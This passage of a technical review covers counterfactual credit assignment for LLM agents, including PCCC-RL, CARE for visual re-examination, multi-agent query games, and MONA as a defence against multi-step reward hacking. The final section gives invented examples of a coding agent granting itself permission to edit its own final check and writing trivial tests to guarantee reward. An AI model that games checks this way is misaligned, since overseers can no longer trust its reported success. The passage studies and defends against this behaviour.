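In a sample of 16,000 decisions, the correction raised the variance of the credits from 0.027 to 1.9, and 1% of the decisions carried 26% of the total weight in the update. Meng and colleagues limit these effects by replaying a decision more often when its prediction is likely to be wrong, when it would strongly affect the update, and when replaying it takes little compute.

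They checked the estimates in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every credit exactly. The network's predictions had the right sign for 83.6% of decisions, and the corrected estimates had the right sign for 94.4%, but only after averaging over 256 repetitions. In real training a decision gets at most one replay, so the errors have to average out over many decisions and updates.

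### Choosing the alternative

The distribution $g$ may depend on the history but not on the agent's chosen action. Otherwise, the second term in the credit formula would not be a baseline that drops out of the average update.

Meng and colleagues use a two-action problem to show what can otherwise go wrong. The actions are 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action. The learner picks action 1 with probability $p$, set by a logistic curve as in the patch-testing example, so the correct average update is $p(1-p)$. If the reference value for each action is that action's own reward, each credit is $1-1$ or $0-0$, and the update is zero. The learner doesn't become more likely to pick action 1, the better action, even though every comparison is accurate.

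A badly chosen alternative can also reverse the update. In the patch-testing example, testing is worth 0.80 and skipping is worth 0.70. A third option, deleting the patch, could be worth 0 and never be taken by the learner. If the system compares testing with skipping but compares skipping with deleting, testing gets $+0.10$ and skipping gets $+0.70$. For a learner that tests 80% of the time, the average update becomes $0.16 \times (0.10 - 0.70) = -0.096$ instead of $+0.016$, so training discourages the better action.

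In PCCC-RL's ablation, letting the reference depend on the chosen action lowered the score on MuSiQue, one of the two main benchmarks, by 1.5 points.

The alternative can also come from the learner, as in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026). The credit is then the ordinary advantage.

Surio and colleagues mainly aim to reduce noise. Two branches can end differently because of the decision or because of luck in later steps, so Surio and colleagues use the same random numbers to sample the later text in both. This reduced the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% with independent sampling to 6.9%. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.7%, compared with 40.8% for VinePPO and 37.4% for GRPO. The method generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, and VinePPO generated 3.2 times as many. Giving GRPO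 twice as many tokens raised its average only to 38.1%.

PCCC-RL also shares random numbers between branches, but using independent ones lowered its MuSiQue score by only 0.16 points. The way the numbers are shared may matter. Surio and colleagues point out that with an ordinary shared seed, the branches stop using the same numbers at corresponding points as soon as one contains an extra token. Their method therefore assigns the numbers by turn and line.

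### How far the learner drifts from its copy

The frozen copy is identical to the learner when a batch begins, but the learner then changes. Meng and colleagues bound the effect on the Q-values. Suppose the two policies' action probabilities differ so little that, with suitably shared random numbers, they would choose the same action at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time in every situation. Over $L$ later decisions, they then make all the same choices with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. If they do, the final reward is the same, and otherwise it differs by at most 1. Therefore

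$$\left|Q^{\text{learner}}(h,a) - Q^{\mu}(h,a)\right| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^L.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 16$, the limit is about 0.15. A contrast involves two Q-values, so it could change by up to 0.30, enough to reverse most of the contrasts in the patch-testing example.

The measured drift was much smaller. Meng and colleagues compared the credits under the old copy and the updated learner at 1,200 decision points on MuSiQue:

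| Updates between refreshes | Step size | Mean change in credit | Final MuSiQue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 0.0050 | 37.3% |
| 1 (default) | normal | 0.0099 | 36.8% |
| 1 | double | 0.0196 | 36.4% |
| 8 | half | 0.0202 | 36.5% |
| 8 | normal | 0.0392 | 36.1% |
| 8 | double | 0.0710 | 36.4% |

At the default setting, the mean change was 0.0138 for searching, 0.0108 for verification, 0.0072 for reading and 0.0055 for final answers. This order makes sense because a search affects what evidence the agent can find later, while a final answer ends the run.

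The bound allows for the worst case, in which every different choice changes the outcome. In practice, many different choices lead to the same result, and some changes affect both branches equally and cancel. In the patch-testing example (with no second chance after skipping), a change of 0.0099 in the contrast for testing corresponds to about 3 percentage points in the repair rate. A change of 0.0710 corresponds to about 24 points, enough to raise a learner's repair rate from one in ten to one in three, past the point where testing becomes worthwhile.

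Yet the final scores showed no clear trend. They ranged from 36.0% to 37.3% across the twelve settings tested, and the setting with the most drift was near the middle. Repeated runs at one setting typically varied by more than a point, which could hide a small effect. Drift also probably hardly matters when the credits are this noisy, since their standard deviation of about 1.4 is far larger than a shift of 0.07.

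### Results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue

HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from several passages. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, eight times with each method. Each run could generate up to 100 million tokens, including replays. The score is the percentage of questions with both a correct answer and complete supporting evidence.

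The most informative comparisons are with CM-RL, which has no replays, and AM-CF, which has the same access to replays but trains on a network's uncorrected predictions of credit. C3 (contextual counterfactual credit assignment), which Meng and colleagues adapted to their agent, directly uses the observed differences between branches. CM-RL and PCCC-RL also penalize unsupported claims and attempts to read the evaluator's hidden data.

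| Method | Use of replays | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| CM-RL | none | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| AM-CF | uncorrected predictions | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3 | observed differences | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PCCC-RL | corrected predictions | 56.7% | 36.8% |

PCCC-RL beat AM-CF by 4.19 points on HotpotQA and 3.86 on MuSiQue, and was ahead in all eight pairs of runs on both. With two other models, the gains over AM-CF were similar on HotpotQA and somewhat smaller on MuSiQue.

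But C3 came within 0.9 points of PCCC-RL on both benchmarks without the prediction-and-correction scheme. C3 achieved over 80% of PCCC-RL's improvement over CM-RL, so most of the benefit seems to come from using real differences between branches. C3 also gave slightly better answers when the supporting evidence was ignored, and it scored 0.2 points higher on a third benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

On HotpotQA, PCCC-RL beat AM-CF by 5.1 points on questions with only one route to the answer and by 2.8 points when the passages offered a second route. As in the patch-testing example, a good search or check matters less when the continuation policy can succeed without it, so scoring it accurately helps less.

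Meng and colleagues also compared the update rules by using each to make a single update to the same model from the same replays. PCCC-RL's rule beat a rule that used a fitted score by 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, but both 95% intervals included zero. On MuSiQue, the rule that used the observed differences directly gained the most, 0.82 points, compared with 0.53 for PCCC-RL's rule. The correction's advantage therefore appears only in complete training runs, where each method also collects its own data.

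### Credit for verification

Meng and colleagues tested which credits mattered by removing them for one type of action at a time and scoring those actions by the whole run's result, as in ordinary training. The MuSiQue score fell by 1.18 points without credit for searching, by 1.10 without credit for verification, and by about 0.7 without credit for reading or for final answers.

This suggests that a whole-run score is a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile. The evidence is modest because scores varied by 1.8 points between runs without verification credit, and Meng and colleagues did not separate an action's importance from how often the agent takes it. With the credit, the agent took 6.6 actions per MuSiQue question, compared with 6.9 under AM-CF, and repeated itself less often, so it had not simply learned to do more of everything.

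In other tests, the PCCC-RL agent relied more on its evidence than the AM-CF agent did. When researchers deleted a passage that the answer depended on, the PCCC-RL agent responded correctly 74.8% of the time and the AM-CF agent 68.7%. In the Cedar Museum example, the AM-CF agent still named the city after the birthplace passage was deleted, while the PCCC-RL agent replied that the evidence did not give the founder's birthplace.

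Even with accurate replay, these gains depend on reliably scoring how the branches ended. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier labels used in training, PCCC-RL fell to 30.2% on MuSiQue, almost level with AM-CF at 30.1%.

### Cost, and where other methods win

When both methods generated the same number of tokens, PCCC-RL needed 14% more computation than CM-RL. But many of PCCC-RL's tokens went into replays, which left fewer for ordinary training runs. When both methods used the same number of tokens in ordinary runs, replay roughly doubled the total computation.

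The best method also depends on the budget. In the table below, "uniform replay" gives every decision the same chance of a replay instead of favoring the ones that seem most informative. The scores are for MuSiQue:

| Total computation ($10^{19}$ operations) | C3 | Uniform replay | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32.4% | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| 1.6 | 35.9% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| 2.6 | 37.6% | 39.5% | 36.8% |

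At the largest budget, both of the other methods overtook PCCC-RL, but scores varied by more than 3 points between runs, so the order is uncertain. On HotpotQA, PCCC-RL stayed ahead at all three budgets. In smaller tests on other kinds of task, C3 beat PCCC-RL in ALFWorld (77.9% against 74.4%) but trailed it in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks (70.8 against 72.9).

### Judging a step in hindsight

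Replay may be too expensive or impossible, so some methods use a language model's judgment instead. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce one called HCAPO. It shows the learner the successful outcome of a run and computes how probable each of the run's actions then seems. Actions that score above the run's average get more credit. (Zhang describes HCAPO as generating alternative continuations, but it only rescores the actions that the agent took.)

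The idea has a sound basis. If rewards are 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{V^{\pi}(s)}.$$

Suppose we ignore the penalty for running the test in the patch-testing example. A learner that tests in 80% of its runs succeeds in 85% of the runs with a test and 70% of those without, or 82% overall. Tests therefore appear in 82.9% of its successful runs. The ratio $82.9/80$ equals $85/82$, so counting actions in successful runs recovers the learner's own Q-value without any replays.

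HCAPO departs from this formula in two ways. Its numerator is the model's estimate of how likely the action is given the outcome, which may differ from how often the learner takes that action in successful runs. Its denominator is the average score of the actions in the run, instead of the learner's original probability for the action. An obvious, routine action can therefore score well even if it made no difference.

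A model given the outcome may also undervalue verification, as the teachers that had seen the solution did. HCAPO reduces this risk by never subtracting credit from an action in a successful run. But in a failed run with a reward of 0, every action gets the same hindsight value, so that value doesn't distinguish a useful check from a later mistake. Replay could still detect that the check was useful.

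Rescoring took only 8.3% of HCAPO's training time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO succeeded in 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The figures for GRPO, from an earlier paper, were 77.6% and 66.1%. HCAPO's WebShop runs also became shorter, at about 5.8 steps compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent dropped redundant actions. But they did not compare the hindsight scores with replayed outcomes, so some of the dropped actions may have been checks that are useful on other tasks.

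### Imagining the alternative

Other methods use a model to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang discusses two, C3 and CCPO (counterfactual credit policy optimization). According to Zhang, C3 replaces one turn with a default action and usually has a language model estimate what follows. Meng and colleagues instead describe C3 as executing the alternatives, as their adapted version does. CCPO treats each turn like a treatment in a medical study. Its guarantee depends on causal assumptions, including that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

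Zhang warns that changing the default action or continuation policy changes what is estimated, and this applies to imagined runs too. A strong model that imagines its own behavior acts as a reference policy, even if nobody intended it to. This can reverse the average update, as in the patch-testing example, while a new default that depends only on the history affects only the noise.

When the learner finishes the chosen branch and a model only estimates the value of the other, a poor estimate doesn't necessarily bias the update. If the model is given only the history before the action, its estimate is a baseline, and errors in it add only noise. If the model is also given the chosen action or what happened afterward, as when it reviews a finished run, its estimate can vary with the action and bias the update.

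### When the tools can't be restored

Meng and colleagues tested PCCC-RL where replay is easiest, because the agent searches a small, fixed set of passages on a local server and the same query always returns the same results. In nearly 40,000 checks, they found no difference between the saved and restored states.

Real tools are often harder to return to an earlier state. Zhang lists services that time out or limit requests, web pages that have changed since the last visit, programs that give different results each time, and users who may not reply the same way twice. Feeding the conversation back to the model doesn't restore any of these conditions. It may not even reproduce the model's internal state exactly, so Zhang recommends running the same branch several times to see how much the results vary with no deliberate change.

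Small replay failures may be tolerable. Meng and colleagues show that if the probabilities of what happens in each branch are off by at most $\delta$, the credit is off by at most $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the error could reach 0.10, as large as the learner's entire contrast for testing in the patch-testing example.

Surio and colleagues suggest storing the results of web requests so that repeated requests get the same response within a training step. This keeps shared steps consistent, but an alternative search may send a request with no stored result. A coding agent is easier to replay if all its work stays inside a virtual machine that the developers can copy. If it has sent an email or changed a customer's account, they can't undo that action to try another, so they need a simulated service. The replay then measures the action's value in the simulation.

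## Visual search: when a second look is worth its cost

Replay is especially simple when an agent's only tool crops a fixed image, because the same crop always shows the same thing. In *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026) use this property to study a single verification decision. Their agent answers questions about large photographs and maps, where the relevant detail typically fills less than 1% of the frame. It requests close-up crops until it has a candidate answer, then either gives that answer or looks again.

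For a learner $\pi$ in state $h$, they define the value of another look as

$$\tau^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h, \text{look}) - Q^{\pi}(h, \text{answer}) - \lambda\, c(h),$$

where $c(h)$ is the cost of the extra crop and $\lambda$ is the price per unit of cost. This is the contrast from the patch-testing example with the cost written separately. The difference between the Q-values can itself be negative. In three of six printed examples from existing models, the model had the right answer, looked again and changed it to a wrong one.

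### Who finished the replays in RESEE

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, RESEE, contains 3,227 search runs with 8,827 recorded decisions. The model looked again in 1,131 of these decisions and answered from the evidence it had in the other 7,696. Chen and colleagues labeled 1,862 decisions by comparing the outcomes of both choices. Of 883 second looks, only 279 (31.6%) had positive value, while 918 of 979 decisions to answer (93.8%) were safe to keep.

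The model was poor at predicting which second looks would help. Before each one, it recorded an unresolved point and rated the risk that its answer would change. A randomly chosen worthwhile look had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen worthless one about 54.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The reason for looking was a better predictor. About 49% of looks were worthwhile when the model recounted objects after its partial counts disagreed, but only 23% were when it returned to a candidate it had rejected.

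These labels are not the Q-values of any learner in training. According to the paper's appendix, the model Qwen3-VL-Plus wrote the runs after being given the correct answer, which steered its search to the right place. For the "look" branch, Chen and colleagues used the model's own continuation, which reached the correct answer in 99.3% of runs. For the "answer" branch, they cut the run short and required an answer from the evidence gathered so far. Since looking almost always led to success, the label mainly reflects whether answering at once would have been wrong.

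They don't report how many times they ran each branch, and they didn't repeat the labeling with another model, which could change the labels in either direction. A weaker model might gain nothing from a look labeled worthwhile, because it could look in the wrong place or misread the crop. It might also need a look labeled worthless if it had misread the earlier crops. Three human raters agreed with the labels in 83.3% of their judgments, but they judged the same two continuations, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels hold for other models.

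In one of the printed failures, a trained agent had to find the parking lot nearest to a museum on a map. It made ten crops, none of which contained the museum's label, and then answered incorrectly from memory. A model that knew the answer would have turned to the right part of the map, so another look was worth a lot if that model finished the task but little if the learner did.

### How CARE assigns credit

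Their training method, CARE (Counterfactual Advantage for Re-Examination), does use the learner's own continuation. The learner first imitates RESEE runs, which teaches it to write an explicit verdict at each decision. Reinforcement learning then follows these steps:

1. The learner completes a run as usual.
2. At up to three decisions in the run, the system returns to that point and forces the opposite verdict.
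3. The same version of the learner finishes the new branch, once per decision.
4. The system subtracts the reward of the "answer" branch from that of the "look" branch, subtracts the price of the look, and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

A positive result makes the learner more likely to look in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. Only the words that state the verdict get this credit. The rest of the run gets its usual GRPO score, so the penalty for looking doesn't count against the reasoning around it.

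If the learner looks with probability $p$, the average update to the verdict is

$$2\beta\, p(1-p)\, \tau^{\pi}(h),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the credit. (Limiting the result can distort this.) The reference here depends on the chosen action, which Meng and colleagues warn against. With only two options this does no harm, because looking gets the contrast and answering gets the same number with its sign reversed. The update is merely twice as large.

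### Results against GRPO

Chen and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters. In the table, a look is worthwhile if the RESEE labels give it positive value. Balanced accuracy averages the share of worthwhile looks taken and the share of worthless looks avoided, so an agent that always looks again, or never does, gets 50%.

| Model and training | Correct answers | Worthwhile looks taken | Worthless looks taken | Balanced accuracy | Looks per run |
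|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, imitation only | 39.3% | 30.4% | 23.5% | 53.5% | 2.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 46.0% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 54.8% | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CARE | 48.5% | 42.3% | 10.6% | 65.9% | 1.97 |
| InternVL3-8B, imitation only | 39.7% | 32.7% | 27.5% | 52.6% | 2.49 |
| InternVL3-8B, GRPO | 44.6% | 26.9% | 16.1% | 55.4% | 2.34 |
| InternVL3-8B, CARE | 46.9% | 44.2% | 12.7% | 65.8% | 2.15 |

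GRPO made both models less likely to take a second look, whether or not it was worthwhile. CARE made them take more of the worthwhile looks and fewer of the worthless ones. Prompting couldn't do this. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B always to look again, it took 95.6% of the worthwhile looks, up from 4.4%, but also 89.7% of the worthless ones, up from 5.9%.

The test of decisions is small, with 288 decisions, of which 52 call for a look. On Qwen3-VL-8B, CARE took 22 of those looks and GRPO took 12. The test also scores the learner against labels that assume a different model finishes the task. CARE's replay estimates ranked a worthwhile look above a worthless one 69% of the time with one replay and 73% with eight. Some noise remains with eight replays because only the replayed branch is repeated, but part of the disagreement between the estimates and the labels may be real, because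 the same look can be worth different amounts to the two models.

To compare the methods at the same number of looks, Chen and colleagues penalized GRPO for each look until it averaged 1.97 looks per run, the same as CARE. GRPO's accuracy was then 45.8%, 2.7 points below CARE's, and its balanced accuracy was 55.7%. The methods still differed in training computation, because CARE adds as many as three partial runs to every training run. GRPO might also have improved with that much extra computation, as it did in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

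CARE was more accurate than GRPO on each of six datasets that neither method was trained on, and it used fewer looks. The accuracy gains ranged from 1.5 points on HR-Bench 8K, which tests fine detail in very large images, to 4.0 points on VistaHop, where questions require several linked observations.

Removing parts of CARE shows which ones matter. All these figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | Correct answers | Balanced accuracy |
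|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 48.5% | 65.9% |
| Replay repeats the same verdict | 44.2% | 53.8% |
| Credit spread over the whole run | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Price charged to the whole run | 46.5% | 61.2% |
| No price for looking | 45.4% | 54.7% |

The first loss is easy to explain. Two runs with the same verdict differ only by luck, so on average only the penalty remains, and training discourages every second look. The last row is harder to explain. Without the penalty, CARE was no better than GRPO, yet the penalty was only $\lambda = 0.0002$ per unit of the cost $c(h)$. Unless $c(h)$ is in the hundreds, the penalty is tiny compared with a reward of 1 and determines the sign only when both branches end alike. Such ties are probably common, but nothing in the theory suggests that breaking them should account for the whole gain.

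### Checks whose results go unused

The argument for using the learner's own policy is strongest when the learner ignores what a second look reveals. The outcome then tends to be the same with or without the look, so the difference in score is roughly minus the penalty for looking, and training discourages the look. If a stronger model finished the task instead, the look would still score highly even though the learner gets nothing from it.

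Agents often ignore useful findings. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In over 90% of runs on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents read that a command would return the full solution, but they called it in under 7%. Some of this may be restraint, since a model could regard a file named "solution" as off limits. But reasoning effort also mattered. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at low effort and 46% at high effort. The same discovery can therefore become more valuable when an agent reasons more, even if its search doesn't change.

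The learner's own Q-values have the same weakness. As in the patch-testing example, training may remove a check before the learner has the skill to use it.

### When looking dies out

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, observed this in a model that could zoom into images and pick out video frames. They first taught it these operations from examples, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The share of runs that used a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero in 240 updates. Given its skill at that stage, the model did better by reasoning in text alone, so it was correct for training to discourage the operations.

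They then added a bonus for using visual operations. The share of runs using them still dropped at first and stayed flat for about 150 updates, while looking remained the worse choice. After about 200 updates the model began to benefit from what it saw, and it eventually used visual operations in about 80% of runs. Its accuracy on V\*, a test of small details, was 84.3%, compared with 81.1% without the bonus. Its average over four benchmarks rose by 2.5 points. So the learner's early Q-values poorly predicted what looking would be worth after practice.

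A check that already works can also disappear during training if the learner rarely tries it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but after it fails twice, the other tool is the better choice. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the models' training before reinforcement learning, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

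A GRPO group can teach the switch only if at least one of its attempts makes the switch and wins. They found that the expected number of such groups predicted whether a training run would learn the switch. The chance was 10% when about 10 such groups were expected, 50% at about 35 and 90% at about 80. With four or eight times the original amount of training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed out of reach.

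CARE handles rare looks better than it handles a learner that uses them poorly. Because it forces the opposite verdict, it tries a look even where the learner almost never would. But the update still contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$. The learner also doesn't train on the replayed branches, so the forced looks measure how well it uses the evidence but give it no practice.

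The learner avoided this trap in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where it began with many examples of looking. Their imitation data contained 450 second looks, but only 95 after they removed those labeled worthless. CARE reached 48.5% when it started from the full set and 47.4% from the reduced one, while GRPO did slightly better from the reduced set (46.6% against 46.0%). The differences are small, but they fit the idea that CARE can use extra looks as practice and then prune them.

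### Paying the learner to keep looking

Su and colleagues' bonus shrinks as the model looks more. If $u$ is the share of attempts at a question that use a visual operation and $H$ is the target share, each such attempt earns an extra

$$\alpha \max(H - u,\ 0).$$

The bonus disappears above the target, and a separate penalty applies to attempts with too many operations. This supports practice at taking second looks without rewarding them indefinitely.

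The learner can still earn the bonus without learning to use visual operations well. Su and colleagues repeated the training with a model that had seen no examples of recovering from a bad crop. It used more visual operations, but a growing share of them failed, and it ignored the results and answered from text. The bonus thus rewarded checks that the learner's own Q-values would have discouraged. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a similar limit for a bonus given when a run used a tool successfully. The share of runs with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally.

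More looking would help with only some of the remaining errors. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined 370 questions that a trained model got wrong both with and without a cropping tool. The model didn't crop the image in 271 of them. In the other 99, it cropped and still failed, often because it chose the wrong region or made poor use of what the crop showed.

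CARE's milder remedy is a small reward for keeping both verdicts reasonably likely. Without it, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.2%, and the learner took 34.6% of the worthwhile looks instead of 42.3%. When Chen and colleagues made the reward ten times larger, accuracy also fell, to 46.1%.

### When someone else has to use the result

A check can also be worthless because its result never reaches whoever needs it. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each of two agents must choose among options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must make a query, which carries a 0.10 penalty and means giving up a local reward worth up to 0.35. The query helps only if that agent then posts a warning and its partner heeds it.

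Gemma-2-2B made the query 78% of the time but passed the information on only 9% of the time, and its teams never succeeded. When that model acts afterward, a query uses resources and brings almost no benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol queried, passed on the result and succeeded every time.

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's prompts to raise its score. With the new prompts, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. Queries had become unnecessary in the training games because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value and the new prompts told the model to avoid it. But with these prompts, success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when the link was reversed. The original prompts achieved 89% and 100% in the same two tests. Q-values that are accurate under the learner's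 own policy can therefore still remove a check that the agent needs elsewhere.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays games that look identical but hide different unsafe options. Let $G(h)$ be how much more a run with the query earns than the best run without it when the hidden state is $h$. If the agent queries in every one of the matched games, its credit is

$$\max\left(0,\ \min_h G(h)\right),$$

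and otherwise it is zero. A shortcut that works for one hidden state fails for another, so it can't replace the query.

CREDIT also addresses the trap directly by training in stages. It first trains the decision to query, assuming that the warning is correct and the partner heeds it. It then trains the warning and the partner's use of it, and finally all three together without these assumptions. The query is therefore valued first under a near-ideal continuation and later under the real one. After this training, Muse Spark 1.1 queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game.

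After CREDIT, the weaker OLMo-7B succeeded in 42% of games, compared with 3% after GEPA, but it queried 99% of the time, so it still wasted many queries. Even Muse Spark 1.1 kept querying in the reversed game, where the query beat the best alternative in only 7% of cases. CREDIT changes prompts rather than the model's weights. The comparison with GEPA covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the stages contributed.

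### Tests that coding agents write

For coding agents, more tests don't reliably mean more solved tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and used prompts to encourage or discourage new test files:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
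|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved tasks was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the tests were worthless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run existing tests or quick checks, and each agent tried each task only once per prompt. Averaging over all tasks could also hide a test that is valuable in one place and wasteful in another. *SWE Atlas* (2026) suggests that the quality of tests matters more than their number, since stronger models wrote fewer tests but caught the right failures more often.

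Measuring single steps by replay is harder for coding agents than in image search. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed runs in which agents looked for the files they needed to change. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points, which took 12.7 hours in total, and still couldn't tell which steps had affected the outcome. Using language models to judge the steps wasn't a good substitute, because including the later part of a run led them to blame later steps. Training needs less precision, since errors can average out over many decisions, but this averaging requires many replays.

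### Harms too rare to move the average

All these values depend on what the reward measures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that coding agents made to speed up slow programs. Only 11% of the changes came with a performance test. The researchers reran 30 changes that developers had accepted, and nearly half altered the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. If the reward is for passing those tests, a check that would reveal such a change earns no reward, whichever policy acts next.

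Suppose an agent's change deletes customer data in one run in 1,000, and a check that always prevents this lowers the reward by 0.05. If the deletion counts as an ordinary failure, with a loss of 1, the check is worth $0.001 \times 1 - 0.05 = -0.049$, even to an agent that uses the result perfectly. If the reward counts the deletion as a loss of 100, the check is worth $0.001 \times 100 - 0.05 = +0.05$.

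Replay can easily miss a harm like this, since 1,000 replays have a 37% chance of containing no deletion. CARE would also have to raise its limit on each difference to avoid recording a loss of 100 as a loss of 1. CREDIT uses the worst hidden state, so it can account for a rare harm if the designers included the dangerous state. But because it ignores probabilities, it can favor a resource-intensive check against something that almost never happens.

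## MONA: an overseer's judgment replaces the agent's own future

A reward may contain a flaw that lets the agent earn it without doing the intended work. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. If the learner will exploit the flaw later in a run, training on its own Q-values credits the earlier steps that made the exploit possible, even if those steps look harmless.

### What a trusted finisher can fix

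In an invented example, a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for passing a final check, which it does 60% of the time by doing the task. Before it starts, it can give itself permission to edit the file that contains the check. Taking this permission lowers the final reward by 0.01, but the agent has learned to use it to make the check pass every time. Under the agent's own policy, taking the permission is worth 0.99 and not taking it is worth 0.60, so training favors taking it by 0.39.

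If the task is instead finished by a trusted reference policy that is equally skilled but never edits the check, taking the permission is worth 0.59 and the contrast is −0.01. The credit disappears because the permission helps only if a later step exploits it.

This doesn't work for every flaw. Suppose instead that the agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes. The agent earns this reward 60% of the time when the tests are thorough, but it always earns it when they are trivial, as would any other policy that wrote the program.

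| Who writes the program | Value of thorough tests | Value of trivial tests | Contrast for thorough tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Trusted, more skilled reference | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Optimal policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

No continuation policy can make thorough tests score higher than trivial ones, because trivial tests already guarantee the maximum reward. Even a perfectly trustworthy programmer would receive that reward after trivial tests. To favor thorough tests, the designers have to change what the test-writing step is rewarded for.

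### Two training targets

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop passing later rewards back to earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic (short-sighted) because each step trains only on its immediate reward. Foresight comes from an overseer, a person or a model, who judges how useful the action will be later and adds that judgment to the reward as approval.

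For action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the two methods maximize

$$\underbrace{r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{r(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)}_{\text{MONA}}$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the last step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. MONA uses this approval in place of the later rewards that ordinary training adds to $r$. Farquhar and colleagues implement this by splitting each run into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and applying a normal policy gradient update to the steps.

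In the test-writing example, the tests earn nothing immediately. Suppose the overseer reads them and gives thorough tests an approval of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1:

| Credit given to the tests | Thorough | Trivial | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payment | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Later payment + approval | 1.50 | 1.10 | +0.40 |
| Later payment + 0.1 × approval | 0.69 | 1.01 | −0.32 |
| Approval alone (MONA) | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |

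The middle rows show that approval can also help as an ordinary extra reward, but only if its weight is above 0.5. Preventing a hack with a higher reward would require a larger weight, and designers who don't know about the hack can't tell how much is enough. MONA avoids this problem because the later reward doesn't compete with the approval. Training still uses that later reward for the program-writing step, so the agent practices writing programs that pass thorough tests.

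Like the safely interruptible learners described earlier, a MONA agent is meant to disregard something that will happen after the step. Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with a causal diagram. When a MONA agent chooses an action, its training target gives it an incentive to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, which requires at least two steps together. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that this is still progress, because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead its evaluators and less scope to do damage.

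That depends on the size of a step. If the agent submitted its tests and program together, the reward would arrive within the same step and compete with the approval again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which could severely restrict a very capable agent.

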